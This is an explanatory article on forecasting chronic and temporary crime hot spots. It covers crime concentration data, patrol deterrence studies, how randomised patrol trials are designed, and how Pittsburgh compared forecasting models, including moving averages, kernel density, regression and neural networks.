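# Forecasting chronic and temporary crime hot spots, and what randomised patrol trials show

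## Hot spots, crime forecasts and patrol trials

A crime hot spot is a small area, from a street corner to a few blocks, with far more crime than its size would suggest. Hot spot policing means sending officers to these areas instead of spreading them evenly over a beat or district. Many police forces now use statistical models to forecast where hot spots will be in the coming day or week. Researchers have run field trials to test whether extra patrols in hot spots prevent crime, and whether the forecasts help.

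### Where crime concentrates

Weisburd and Zastrow (2021), in *Crime Hot Spots*, counted the crimes that police recorded on each of New York City's 83,547 street segments, a segment being both sides of a street from one intersection to the next. In each of the three years they examined (2010, 2015 and 2020), a little over 1 per cent of segments had a quarter of the crime, between 5 and 6 per cent had half of it, and almost half had none. Violent crime was more concentrated, with about 4 per cent of segments having half of it and roughly three in four having none. The streets with the most crime often lay next to quiet ones, and even in the worst parts of the Bronx most streets were not hot spots. Nearly all the hot spots of 2010 were still hot spots in 2020, although recorded crime had fallen by almost a fifth. These figures leave out crimes at intersections, which made up 13 to 19 per cent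 of reports, even though busy corners are typical hot spots.

Crime is similarly concentrated in other cities. The criminologist David Weisburd compared eight of them in *The Law of Crime Concentration and the Criminology of Place* (2015) and found the levels so alike that he proposed a "law of crime concentration". In Seattle, for example, 4.5 per cent of street segments had half of the crime over 14 years.

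Part of this regularity may be arithmetic. Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar point out in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration* that when there are few crimes relative to the number of streets, they must fall on a minority of streets whatever the cause. This objection applies to rare crimes, but it does not explain the concentration in New York, which recorded fewer than 80,000 violent crimes in 2020. If these had been distributed at random across the city's street segments, about four in ten segments would have had none, and half of the crimes would have fallen on nearly a fifth of the segments. The actual pattern is several times more concentrated.

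A chronic hot spot is a place where crime stays high for years. A temporary hot spot is a place where crime rises above its usual level for a few weeks or months, for example during a gang dispute. The two kinds need different forecasting models, because a count of last year's crimes will find most chronic hot spots but is a poor guide to a rise that began two weeks ago.

### From crime reports to patrols

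The Pittsburgh programme shows how a forecasting cycle runs. In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) divided the city into a grid of square cells 500 feet on a side, a little under six acres each. They forecast the FBI's Part 1 violent crimes (homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault), excluding domestic incidents.

Each week, a model used the times and places of the latest recorded crimes and 911 calls to score each cell for the week ahead. The number of top-scoring cells that go on the map depends on how many officers a force can spare. Pittsburgh chose 36, six in each police zone, half of them chronic and half temporary, which together covered 0.5 per cent of the city. Officers saw the map and visited the cells between 911 calls. The goal was for each hot spot to get 15 minutes of proactive patrol, which is time officers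 spend in a chosen place without a call, in each of the day's three shifts.

One weakness of this loop is that patrols change the data used for the next forecast. If they deter crime in a cell, its count falls, and the model may drop the cell because the patrols worked there. The opposite can happen with offences that have no victim to report them, such as drug possession. Officers who find drugs in a flagged cell add to its count, which can lead the model to flag it again. Fitzpatrick and colleagues chose serious violent crime as their target partly because people tend to report it whether or not police are nearby, though any such model still misses crimes that nobody reports.

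Police predicted where crime would happen long before they had software to do it. At a 2024 US National Academies workshop, the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe described the older method, in which a sergeant sent extra officers wherever he thought trouble was likely. The idea of using an algorithm instead arose around 2009, according to the workshop proceedings, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025).

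Forecasts about places differ from forecasts about people. *Predictive Policing* (2013), a guide from the research organisation RAND, sorts the available methods into four groups, which predict crimes, offenders, the identities of perpetrators, and victims. Chicago's Strategic Subject List made forecasts about people, scoring residents from 0 to 500 on their likelihood of being involved in violence, as shooter or victim. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, reports that the first version did not reduce gun violence, that people on it were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot, and that the city closed the programme in 2019.

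European law also distinguishes between predictions about people and predictions about places. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act bans systems that predict a person's offending solely from profiling or personality traits, but does not ban crime forecasting as such. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list place-based crime prediction among the matters outside the ban. The patrol trials in the following sections all concern places. The distinction does not remove concerns about unfair treatment, because officers sent to a place still meet the people who live there.

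### Why a patrol might deter crime

A 15-minute foot patrol of a few blocks is justified mainly by its effect on potential offenders, because the officer will seldom catch anyone in the act. The National Academies' *Proactive Policing* (2018) describes the main mechanism as perceived risk: potential offenders who see police nearby think they are more likely to be caught, and some pass up an opportunity. Patrols also reduce opportunities for crime because the officer acts as a guardian. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the underlying theory that a crime needs a likely offender and a suitable target in the same place with no capable guardian present.

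The second mechanism stops working when the officer leaves, but perceived risk can last longer because people on the street don't know when the police will be back. How much longer it lasts matters in practice, since even a heavily patrolled hot spot has no officer in it for most of the day.

Police forces usually rely on Koper (1995), *Just Enough Police Presence*, for how long a patrol should stay at a hot spot. Koper used observers' records from hot spots in Minneapolis, made over a year in 1988 and 1989, to measure how long each place stayed free of crime and disorder after a patrol. He analysed them with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until a patient relapses. A stop had to last about 10 minutes before the place stayed quiet significantly longer than it did after a car simply drove through. Stops of 11 to 15 minutes worked best, with diminishing returns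 after that. In a handout for police, the Police Foundation (2015), a US research body, gives the likelihood of crime or disorder in the next half hour as 15 per cent after a drive-through and 4 per cent after a stop of 10 to 16 minutes. It advises stops of that length at least every two hours, at irregular times so that nobody can plan around them.

Koper's result is suggestive rather than firm because the lengths of the stops were not randomised. Officers may have stayed longer when little was going on, in which case the quiet that followed would be partly due to already calm conditions rather than to the stop.

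*Short infrequent police stops maximize crime-free time at street segments* (Vandeviver and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, matched 21,581 GPS-tracked police stops in Antwerp with 45,987 crimes that citizens reported in 2019. Visits of 6 to 15 minutes, once every 24 hours, were associated with the longest intervals before the next crime, even on the worst streets. The visit lengths overlap with those in the smaller study, but once a day is far less often than every two hours. The Antwerp data are also observational, and police presumably return most often to streets where they expect trouble, which would make frequent visits look less useful than they are.

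Random assignment avoids that problem. In *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*, Barnes, Williams and colleagues randomly chose which of 15 hot spots got targeted patrol each day for 248 days. The deterrence that lingered after patrols ended was greatest when police stayed away for four full days after the last day of patrol. Fitzpatrick and colleagues, citing earlier research, instead assumed that this deterrence fades within one or two hours.

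These numbers can't all describe the same thing, and the disagreement affects how to read the evidence. Pittsburgh ran a crossover trial, in which the same areas alternated weekly between treatment and control. Deterrence that fades within hours wouldn't be a problem for this design, but deterrence that lasts for days would carry over into the control weeks and make the trial understate the patrols' effect.

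### What a randomised trial adds

Police departments often judge a programme by comparing crime before and after it. In 2013, Atlanta tried the commercial forecasting software PredPol in two zones. Crime fell by 8 per cent in one and 9 per cent in the other but rose in the zones without the software, and the department then adopted it across the city. The R Street Institute compares this with a randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, which found no meaningful drop in property crime.

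The Atlanta comparison can't show how much crime those two zones would have had without the software. Hot spots add another problem. A cell with three robberies last month will on average have fewer next month even without patrols, because its high count was partly due to chance. Patrols sent to the worst cells will therefore seem to reduce crime even if they have no effect. This is especially likely with temporary hot spots, which by definition end.

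In a randomised trial, researchers first list the hot spots, then randomly assign some of them to get extra patrols. The rest form the control group. Crime that was high by chance when the list was drawn up tends to fall back equally in both groups. The weather and any citywide fall in crime also affect both equally, so the extra patrols are the only systematic difference between them. The control hot spots still get the usual police service, including responses to 911 calls and any patrols officers would have made anyway, so the trial measures the effect of adding patrols to that service.

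Braga and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of hot spot policing, 27 of them randomised, and found that it reduced crime by a small amount on average. The effect was smaller in the randomised studies but still statistically significant.

Analysing only the hot spots that officers actually visited can bias a randomised patrol trial. Officers skip some assigned visits on busy nights, when crime is high, so this analysis would select calmer nights and mistake the calm for an effect of the patrols. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this bias by comparing hot spots according to their randomly assigned group, regardless of the dose, meaning the amount of patrol each one received. However, the measured effect shrinks where officers deliver little of the planned dose, so a weak result may mean either that patrols do not work or that they hardly took place. Good trials therefore record the dose as well.

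Chance also affects a trial's result, so analysts report a confidence interval, a range of effects around the estimate. The method used for a 95 per cent interval would capture the true effect in 95 of 100 repetitions of the trial. If a trial finds 20 per cent less crime, with an interval from a 45 per cent fall to a 5 per cent rise, the result is compatible with patrols having no effect, but also with patrols preventing a third of the crime. Wide intervals are a persistent problem in this field because serious violence is rare in any one grid cell. Pittsburgh had 1,461 such crimes in its study year, about 28 a week across some seven thousand cells.

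Crime may fall inside the hot spots without falling across the city. Patrols can cause displacement, in which crime moves to another place or time, or diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls in places or hours next to those patrolled. Researchers look for both by counting crime in a catchment area, a ring of a block or two around each hot spot. The National Academies describe a Jersey City study designed to do this. After police cracked down on one area of street prostitution, observers saw 45 per cent less of it there, 61 per cent less in the ring one block out and 64 per cent less in the next ring. Offenders told the researchers, in effect, that moving nearby was not worth the risk. This was a single crackdown without randomisation, but the wider review by Braga and colleagues also found diffusion more often than displacement. Counts in a catchment area cannot detect crime that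 moves across town. Spillover can also distort the main result, because patrols look more effective than they are if crime moves into a neighbouring control hot spot, and less effective if the benefits spread there.

A trial can test whether patrol reduces crime or whether a better forecast makes patrol reduce it more, and the two questions are easy to confuse. To test patrol, researchers pick hot spots by any reasonable method and patrol a random half. To test a forecast, they keep the patrols the same and randomise which forecast officers follow, such as a model's map on some days and a crime analyst's on others. If crime falls in the cells that a model chose, compared with similar cells left alone, then patrol worked there, but a list of last year's worst corners might have done just as well. The R Street Institute makes this complaint about the field in general, saying it is hard to tell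 what the algorithm adds beyond "a well-drawn pin map".

Testing forecasts against past crime shows which model would have flagged the most crime, but not how much of that crime a patrol would have prevented. Fitzpatrick and colleagues note that crime at chronic hot spots can stay high even under regular patrol. The model that flags the most crime might therefore send officers where one more visit makes the least difference. There is little field evidence on place-based forecasting. A 2024 review by Youngsub Lee and colleagues, described at the National Academies workshop, screened 161 studies. According to the R Street Institute, only six of them used randomisation, tested the forecasts in the field and allowed for displacement.

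## How chronic and temporary hot spots differ in place and crime type

A map of one year's violent crime shows both kinds of hot spot without distinguishing them. A corner with ten robberies may have had about one a month, or two over most of the year and eight in October. Gorr and Lee (2012), in *Longitudinal Study of Crime Hot Spots*, separated the two kinds using 21 years of serious violent crime reports from Pittsburgh. They first identified the chronic areas, then looked for clusters that remained after accounting for them.

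### Finding both kinds in the same records

Their method was kernel density smoothing, a common way of turning points on a map into a surface. It places a small mound over each crime, highest at the crime itself and sloping away with distance, and adds the mounds together. For n crimes at locations x₁ to xₙ, the density at any point x is

f(x) = (1 / nh²) × Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

where K is the shape of the mound and h, the bandwidth, sets its width. A small bandwidth leaves a separate spike at each address, while a large one merges a violent corner with the quiet streets around it. The hot spots are the areas where the density exceeds a chosen cut-off.

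Over a long period, the surface is highest where crimes keep recurring, so its peaks are mostly chronic hot spots. Like earlier researchers, Gorr and Lee found that chronic hot spots were easy to identify and likely to persist. Most of the temporary hot spots lasted only one month.

Police often map the latest month's crimes and patrol the clusters during the next month. That works at chronic hot spots, but most temporary ones are so short-lived that patrols would arrive after the flare-up had ended. To reach those in time, police would have to forecast new flare-ups. This problem became more important over the 21 years, as the chronic hot spots' share of violent crime shrank and the temporary ones' share grew.

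Gorr and Lee projected from crime records, not from a trial, that their proposed programme would cut serious violent crime in Pittsburgh by roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

### Flare-ups that are only chance

Chance alone would also produce hot spots that last one month. Suppose that 1,000 grid cells each average 0.2 serious violent crimes a month and that the crimes occur independently. The monthly count in a cell then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events, in which the probability of k crimes is e^(−0.2) × 0.2^k / k!. The probability is 0.819 for no crimes, 0.164 for one, and 0.0175 for two or more.

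In a typical month, about 18 of the 1,000 cells will have at least two crimes, and together they will have about 36 of the month's 200 crimes. That is 18 per cent of the crime in less than 2 per cent of the area, so on a map these cells would look like excellent targets. The next month they will average 0.2 crimes each, like every other cell, or three or four in total. This fall of about 90 per cent would happen without any patrols. It is called regression to the mean, and it is why before-and-after comparisons make hot spot patrols look more effective than they are.

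Violent crime on real streets is often sparser than this. *The Temporal (In)Stability of Violent Crime Hot Spots Between Months* covers 26,555 violent crimes on 14,106 street segments in St. Louis over 60 months, an average of one crime per segment every 32 months. The hot spots varied a great deal from month to month. A few segments had a seasonal pattern, but most were unpredictable. With so few crimes per street, however, the list of hot spots would change every month even if each street's underlying risk stayed the same.

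The same caution applies to *The Concentration-Dynamics Tradeoff in Crime Hot Spotting* (Mohler, Short and Brantingham, 2017), which divided Los Angeles into squares 200 metres on a side and, for each period, flagged the smallest set of squares that contained a quarter of all robberies. Only 2.9 per cent of the flagged squares were flagged again the next week, compared with 11.9 per cent from month to month and 47.2 per cent from year to year. Mohler and colleagues expect random fluctuations to dominate at the shortest scales. For example, one street may have more car thefts today because more old Honda Civics happen to be parked there.

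A test for genuine temporary hot spots has to hold the chronic pattern fixed. Haberman and Ratcliffe did this in *The Predictive Policing Challenges of Near Repeat Armed Street Robberies*, using 3,556 armed street robberies that took place in Philadelphia in 2009. They counted the pairs of robberies close in both distance and time. Then they kept every robbery at its location, shuffled the dates 999 times, and counted the close pairs again after each shuffle. A corner that was equally dangerous all year would have about as many close pairs after the shuffling as before.

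Pairs of robberies within a week and about a block of each other (1 to 400 feet) were 80 per cent more common in the real data than in the shuffled data. The excess was 31 per cent at two blocks and 16 per cent at three. By the second week, the excess had disappeared except at the exact location of the first robbery.

The risk of robbery rises briefly after a robbery nearby, but by far less than the raw counts in a flare-up suggest. In the imaginary grid, a cell with two crimes in a month has had ten times its monthly average, but an 80 per cent increase in risk would raise its chance of another crime in the following week from about 5 per cent to about 8 per cent.

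### Rules for starting and stopping patrols

Any rule for sending patrols to flare-ups has to balance false alarms against missed flare-ups. Suppose disputes have raised the true rate in ten of the 1,000 cells to one crime a month per cell. If two crimes in a month trigger an alarm, about three of these ten cells will set it off, but so will about 17 of the ordinary cells. Roughly one alarm in eight will be real. Raising the threshold to three crimes makes about two alarms in five real, but the rule then catches, on average, fewer than one of the ten flare-ups.

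Researchers explored this choice by simulating an early warning system on Pittsburgh's records from 2000 to 2010. The system assigned constant prevention work to chronic hot spots, which it located by kernel density smoothing. Elsewhere, it used simple rules with adjustable thresholds to detect flare-ups, predict whether they would persist, and decide when to send and withdraw police. The researchers varied these thresholds and the size of the chronic area to find the best combinations.

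The measure of success was the percentage of serious violent crimes "exposed to prevention", meaning that they happened where and when the programme would have had police at work. This was plotted against the percentage of the city's area that police would have to cover. Pittsburgh's records suited this exercise because hot spot policing had hardly affected them. Zone commanders had used saturation patrols in only two places during those years, and only briefly.

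The most efficient programme covered the hottest chronic areas first and then added temporary hot spots, which brought more benefit than adding more chronic areas. Each chronic area added is less violent than the one before, so at some point the next one is expected to have less violence in the coming weeks than a block elsewhere that is in the middle of a flare-up. Patrols can also leave that block when the flare-up ends, whereas a chronic area needs attention all year.

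Like any test on past records, the simulations measured coverage, not how much crime the patrols would prevent.

### Where each kind lies

In the same simulations, chronic hot spots were limited to Pittsburgh's large commercial areas and the housing next to them, while temporary hot spots were scattered across the city. Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their 2017–18 trial, where temporary hot spots were spread through residential and small commercial areas.

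Temporary hot spots covered more of the city over the year than chronic ones did. Cells forecast as chronic at any time in the trial made up 1.8 per cent of the city, and those forecast as temporary made up 9.0 per cent. On a single week's map, each kind took up only about a quarter of 1 per cent. Over the trial, temporary hot spots therefore covered about 36 times their weekly area, compared with about seven times for chronic ones. The chronic list also changed, because cells near the cut-off trade places as new crimes enter the count and old ones drop out.

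Some of this contrast comes from the forecasting method. A model based on recent changes will flag different parts of the city over time, whether those changes are real or due to chance. The footprints therefore show where the forecasts sent patrols, and they probably exaggerate how far the underlying risk moved.

Los Angeles had a similar pattern. Mohler and colleagues compared the largest group of adjoining hot spot squares with the size expected if the same number of hot spots were placed at random among squares that had any crime. For burglary over seven years, the largest group had 74 squares, against 12 expected by chance. For robbery over a single month, it averaged 4.9 squares, against 6.5 expected. Long-term hot spots therefore join up into districts, while short-term ones are mostly scattered. This fits the Pittsburgh maps, although chance flare-ups would also produce scattered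 squares.

Seattle fits this pattern less well. Weisburd, Groff and Yang (2009), in *Understanding Developmental Crime Trajectories at Places*, sorted the city's street segments by their crime over 16 years and found chronic ones throughout the city, often with very different streets nearby. One likely reason is that smoothing blends a violent street with its neighbours, so a single bad street in a quiet residential area may fall below the cut-off for a chronic hot spot, even though it would stand out in a count of individual streets. The Seattle work also used recorded crime in general, while the Pittsburgh work used only serious violence.

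A street flagged as a temporary hot spot may actually have a mild chronic problem. If a street outside the large chronic areas has a few violent crimes every year, two of them will sometimes fall in the same month, and an early warning rule could then flag the street as temporary.

### Steady opportunities and short disputes

Fitzpatrick and colleagues suggest that chronic hot spots result from steady flows of potential targets and offenders, as on a busy commercial street. They say temporary hot spots may come from gang disputes, or from repeat offending by people who are in an area only briefly. The trial did not test these explanations.

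The evidence for the explanation of chronic hot spots is good, though correlational. In Seattle, Weisburd and colleagues compared crime on each street with measures of opportunity, including public facilities, public transport, street lighting and business sales. They also measured social disorganisation (conditions thought to weaken a community's control over its streets), using indicators such as property values, physical disorder, unsupervised teenagers and voting. Streets with more opportunities for crime and more disorganisation tended to have more crime, and the two sets of measures together predicted a street's long-term pattern well. Trends in the wider area explained only a minority of the differences between streets.

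Juvenile crime in Seattle is an example of how opportunity affects where crime happens. Over 14 years, only 86 street segments had a third of the incidents in which police arrested a juvenile, and the segments with the most incidents tended to be places where young people spend their time.

The causes of temporary hot spots are less certain. Haberman and Ratcliffe describe two explanations for crimes that follow one another closely. Under the "boost" hypothesis, an offender learns from a successful crime that the area is a good one, and he or an associate comes back. Under the "flag" hypothesis, lasting features of the place attract offenders, who may be unconnected. A boost would produce a true temporary hot spot, while lasting features would tend to produce a chronic one.

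For burglary, researchers have found signs of a boost. When burglaries in the Netherlands were close in space and time, police more often attributed them to the same offender. In Merseyside, England, such burglaries were more likely to share a method. But Haberman and Ratcliffe had no offender data for the Philadelphia robberies they studied, so they could not tell which explanation applied.

Retaliation is one possible cause of clusters of shootings. An earlier Philadelphia study that Haberman and Ratcliffe discuss found that shootings clustered within about one block and two weeks of each other. This pattern would fit reprisals, but the study had no data to show that any of the shootings were reprisals. Other Philadelphia research found that shootings fell by 28 to 47 per cent, depending on the police district, after police arrested someone for illegally carrying a gun. The drop would make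 sense if a few armed people were responsible for many of the temporary rises in shootings. It could also be regression to the mean, because police are likely to make such arrests where there have just been many shootings.

### Robbery, assault and shootings

Robbery appears to be the most chronic of the street crimes. Haberman and Ratcliffe found 52 hot spots with at least ten armed street robberies each in 2009. They divided the year into 13 periods of 28 days and measured how evenly each hot spot's robberies were spread over them. Their index is h = 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of the hot spot's robberies that fell in period i. It is zero if all the robberies fall in one period and 0.923 if they are spread evenly.

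The hot spots averaged 0.84, and the lowest scored 0.72. If robberies fell at random through the year at a constant rate, a hot spot with n robberies would have an expected score of (12/13) × (1 − 1/n), which is 0.86 for 14 robberies, the average for these hot spots. The typical robbery hot spot was therefore about as steady as a place with constant risk.

These stable hot spots also had many short bursts of robbery. About 43 per cent of the robberies in the 52 hot spots belonged to a near-repeat chain, a series in which each robbery was within 1,200 feet and seven days of another. The hot spots with the most such robberies were no less stable than the rest because the chains recurred at different times of year, which makes these bursts part of a chronic problem.

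Still, 571 of the 888 near-repeat robberies that Haberman and Ratcliffe identified happened outside the 52 hot spots, and these are the better candidates for temporary hot spots. They would be hard to catch, because 251 of the city's 363 chains consisted of only two robberies and 89.5 per cent of all chains ended within seven days. A monthly count like the one in Pittsburgh can't distinguish a three-day flare-up from a three-week one.

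Robbery hot spots also appear relatively stable in Los Angeles, where 47.2 per cent were in the same place from one year to the next, compared with 28.1 per cent for assault and 23 per cent for burglary. The robbery figure in Chicago was almost the same, at 46.5 per cent. Mohler and colleagues had expected burglary hot spots to move least, since houses stay where they are while robbers and their victims move about. Assault hot spots were especially unstable over short periods, with less than 1 per cent overlap from week to week.

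More stable robbery hot spots cover more land, but the increase is modest. Capturing a quarter of Los Angeles robberies took 0.3 per cent of the city's land with monthly hot spots and 0.8 per cent with yearly ones. The area rose less than threefold, while the overlap rose about fourfold. A fixed patrol plan is therefore less of a disadvantage for robbery than for a crime whose hot spots move more.

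None of these studies sorted crimes into chronic and temporary hot spots as the Pittsburgh study did, so they give only indirect evidence of the crime mix in each. Robbery probably makes up more of the violence at chronic hot spots, which lie in the commercial areas where people carry cash. Shootings may make up more of it at temporary ones if disputes cause them. The evidence on assault is mixed, since assault hot spots moved more than robbery hot spots in Los Angeles, but some places have high assault counts for years.

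The Bronx had several such places, and the timing of crime there differed by type. Between 2006 and 2010, assaults, shootings and murders increased at weekends and peaked around midnight. Robberies were more frequent on weekdays and peaked at 3 p.m., when schoolchildren robbed other schoolchildren of phones and other small electronics near schools and subway stations. A smaller peak in robberies, around midnight to 1 a.m. and mostly at weekends, involved older offenders and victims. Even the worst hot spots had little or no crime during many hours of the week, so a patrol at the wrong hour will miss the violence.

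Property crime offers another comparison. Since chronic hot spots lie in commercial areas, with more shops and parked cars to steal from, one might expect them to have more property crime for each violent crime than temporary hot spots do. The Pittsburgh trial did not find this. Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran regressions whose coefficients express how much crime was associated with each kind of hot spot:

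| Kind of hot spot | Property crime | Violent crime | Property crime per violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic | 0.2356 | 0.0818 | 2.9 |
| Temporary | 0.0693 | 0.0125 | 5.5 |

The temporary hot spots had less property crime and less violent crime than the chronic ones. Their property coefficient was about 29 per cent of the chronic one and their violent coefficient about 15 per cent, so the ratio of property to violent crime was higher at temporary hot spots.

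The exact ratio deserves little weight because its denominator, the estimate of violent crime, is very small. It is also affected by how the cells were selected. Both chronic and temporary cells were chosen for their forecast violence, but violence at a chronic hot spot usually continues, while the violence forecast at a temporary one often doesn't occur. The temporary cell still has its ordinary thefts and burglaries, which raise the ratio even if the place has no special problem with property crime.

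## How Pittsburgh chose its forecasting models

Before the patrols began in 2017, Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested ten forecasting models on six years of Pittsburgh's records. A count of each cell's violent crimes over the past twelve months, one of the simplest models, was the best at picking out the small part of the city that police can patrol. That count finds chronic hot spots. To find temporary ones, the researchers used a neural network and changed its target from the amount of crime in a cell to the amount above the cell's usual level.

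### The records and the test

The records covered 2011 to 2016 and contained 206,150 crime incidents and about a million emergency calls, which the researchers mapped onto a grid of 500-foot cells. Serious violence made up only around 4 per cent of the incidents, assuming it was about as common in those years as in the trial year. The models had to forecast this violence, and the other crimes and the calls were useful mainly as warning signs. A 911 call can be a warning even when no crime report follows, because somebody nearby noticed trouble. There were also about five calls for every recorded incident, which gave the models more data for forecasting a rare crime.

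The researchers used past crime reports and 911 calls as predictors. They left out race, income, arrests and drug offences. Leaving out arrests and drug offences reduces the risk that patrols feed back into the forecasts. They kept calls about drugs, which start with a resident, although people in some neighbourhoods may be readier to call the police.

A model that leaves out race and income cannot score a cell directly by who lives there, but its forecasts can still be related to both. If violence is higher in poor neighbourhoods, a map of past violence will mark those neighbourhoods.

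The researchers tested each model the way an analyst would use it to prepare next week's map. They trained it on two years of records, used it to forecast the following week, and compared the forecast with the crimes that occurred. They then moved the two-year window forward a week and repeated the process, producing roughly 156 weekly forecasts over three years of data. Moving the window stops old patterns from influencing the forecasts indefinitely, but it also limits how many violent crimes a model can learn from.

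### Six families of model

The ten models came from six families. Moving-average models rank cells by their crime count over a fixed past period. They have no weights to estimate, and the analyst chooses only the length of the period. Every crime within the period counts equally, however recent, and crimes in neighbouring cells are ignored.

Kernel density estimation, the smoothing method that Gorr and Lee used to map Pittsburgh's chronic hot spots, spreads each crime over the surrounding area, so a robbery at the edge of one grid cell also raises the score of the cell across the street. This helps when a grid line runs through a violent corner and divides its crimes between two cells, but it also raises the scores of neighbouring cells with little crime.

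Logistic regression combines many predictors into one probability. For a cell with predictor values x₁ to xₘ, the probability of at least one violent crime next week is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ))

The fitting procedure finds the coefficients β that make the past data most likely. With many predictors and few crimes, it will also fit coincidences, such as a run of noise complaints that happened to come before three robberies. Penalised logistic regression reduces this problem by adding a penalty for large coefficients, so a predictor gets a large weight only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

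A Gaussian process treats risk as a smooth surface over space and time, with a rule for how closely the risk at two points should agree. In one common rule, the correlation between two points a distance d apart is e^(−d²/2ℓ²), where the length ℓ is estimated from the data. Points ℓ apart have a correlation of 0.61, and points 3ℓ apart have almost none. The forecast for a cell is a weighted combination of past observations, usually with the largest weights on those nearby and recent. The method also gives a margin of error for each forecast.

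In a self-exciting model, each crime temporarily raises the risk of more crime nearby, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. The model adds these fading increases to a steady background rate, so it can represent both chronic hot spots, through the background rate, and temporary ones, through the increases. Police in Los Angeles tried a self-exciting model called ETAS.

Neural networks pass the predictors through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a non-linear function to it, for example by replacing negative values with zero. With enough units, a network can represent combinations of predictors that a plain regression misses. For example, calls about fights might matter only in cells that have also had a recent robbery. This flexibility requires many weights, which all have to be estimated from the same two years of data.

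### Scoring the forecasts

All ten models rank cells, so the researchers could compare them with a prediction tradeoff curve, which plots the share of crime captured against the share of the city's area flagged. To draw one, an analyst flags the top-scoring cell, then the top two, and so on, recording each time what share of the following week's crimes fell in the flagged cells.

Suppose Pittsburgh's 7,000 or so cells have 28 serious violent crimes in a week. If three of those crimes were in a model's top 70 cells, its curve for that week would have a point at 1 per cent of the area and 10.7 per cent of the crime. If six were in the top 210 cells, it would have another at 3 per cent and 21.4 per cent. Flagging cells at random would give a diagonal line on average, with 1 per cent of the area capturing 1 per cent of the crime. The prediction accuracy index, which divides the share of crime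 by the share of area, describes a single point on the curve. *Early Warning System for Temporary Crime Hot Spots*, the earlier Pittsburgh simulation study, used similar curves.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues scored the models on the partial area under the curve, which measures only the curve's left-hand end, because no force can keep extra officers in 40 per cent of a city. A model could have the best curve overall by telling fairly safe cells from very safe ones, which does not help patrols. At 1 to 3 per cent of the city's area, about what police can patrol, the twelve-month moving average came first.

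Three years is long enough to detect fairly small differences between models. At 28 violent crimes a week, the test period would have had about 4,400. If a model captured a tenth of them, chance alone would shift that share by roughly half a percentage point in either direction. When two models flag many of the same cells, chance affects their results similarly, so the difference between them can be estimated more precisely than either model's share.

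Two models can capture the same amount of crime and send police to very different numbers of places. To measure this, the researchers used selection entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of all a model's selections that went to cell i. In a small example, a model flags two cells a week. One is always cell A, and the other alternates between B and C. Half of the selections go to A and a quarter each to B and C, so H is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2, or 1.5 bits.

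Bits are hard to picture, but they are easy to convert. If a model used n cells equally often, its entropy would be log₂ n, so 2^H is the number of equally used cells that would give the same score. The little model above is equivalent to 2.8 cells, slightly fewer than the three it visits, because it favours A. Three of the values from the Pittsburgh comparison convert as follows:

| Selection entropy | Equivalent number of equally used cells | Share of about 7,000 cells |
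|---|---|---|
| 6.38 bits | 83 | 1.2% |
| 8.42 bits | 343 | 4.9% |
| 10.53 bits | 1,480 | 21% |

The highest of these entropy values would spread patrols as if across 18 times as many cells as the lowest. Models that use a long crime history tend to have low entropy, because one more week of crime barely changes the top of a twelve-month list, while models that respond to recent events tend to have high entropy.

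Entropy is useful only alongside an accuracy score, for choosing between models that capture similar amounts of crime. Picking cells at random would give nearly the maximum entropy, 12.8 bits for 7,000 cells, but the share of crime captured would be no larger than the cells' share of the area. Entropy also does not measure where the cells are. A model could rotate patrols through 343 cells all in one part of town, and residents there would not think the patrols were widely shared.

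### Why a twelve-month count won

A simple count beat models that had far more information, in large part because violent crime is rare and varies greatly between places. At the trial year's rate, an average Pittsburgh cell has about 0.2 serious violent crimes a year. A bad chronic cell might have 12, almost 60 times as many.

Short-term changes are small by comparison. An 80 per cent increase in risk, like the one after armed robberies in Philadelphia, would raise an average Pittsburgh cell from 0.2 crimes a year to a rate of about 0.4, and only for a week. The chronic cell's rate would still be about 30 times as high, so detecting the increase perfectly would improve the top of a model's ranking by almost nothing.

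A long count is also less noisy than a short one. If violent crimes follow a Poisson distribution, a cell that averages three a year will match or exceed the cell that averages 12 in about 45 per cent of months, usually because the two tie at none or one. Over twelve months, the chance of this falls to about 1 per cent. A city has far more moderately violent cells than very violent ones, so with a one-month count many of the moderate cells would reach the top by luck and displace the real chronic hot spots.

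A period longer than a year would reduce the noise further, but the count would then include crimes from before a bar closed or a housing block emptied. Twelve months also covers each season once. A six-month count made in October would give too much weight to places that are violent in summer.

The more complex models had few violent crimes to learn from. Two years of weekly data on 7,000 cells give about 728,000 cell-weeks, of which fewer than one in 200 would have had a serious violent crime. A regression or network must estimate all its weights from these few cases, and every error in a weight adds error to the ranking. If past violence accounts for most of the difference between the worst cells and the rest, the other predictors can easily add more error than information. This reasoning applies to the worst few per cent of cells. Further down the ranking, thousands of cells have had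 no violent crime in a year, so a moving average cannot tell them apart.

### A different target for temporary hot spots

A model that predicts next week's crime count will put chronic cells first if it is any good, whatever its inputs. Adding more recent data does not change this. To find temporary hot spots, Fitzpatrick and colleagues changed the quantity that the neural network predicted. If c is a cell's violent crime count and b its own average over one year, the target is

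y = max(0, c − b)

This is the amount by which the count exceeds the cell's average. The formula sets it to zero when the count is below average.

Two invented cells show how the rankings differ. The busy cell has had 13 violent crimes in the past 52 weeks, spread evenly. The quiet cell has had two, both in the last fortnight, along with a run of emergency calls. In this example, a dispute has raised the quiet cell's risk to the same level as the busy cell's, an expected 0.25 violent crimes next week.

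| | Busy cell | Quiet cell |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes in the past year (moving-average score) | 13 | 2 |
| Usual weekly level, b | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Excess if next week has no crime | 0 | 0 |
| Excess if next week has one crime | 0.75 | 0.96 |
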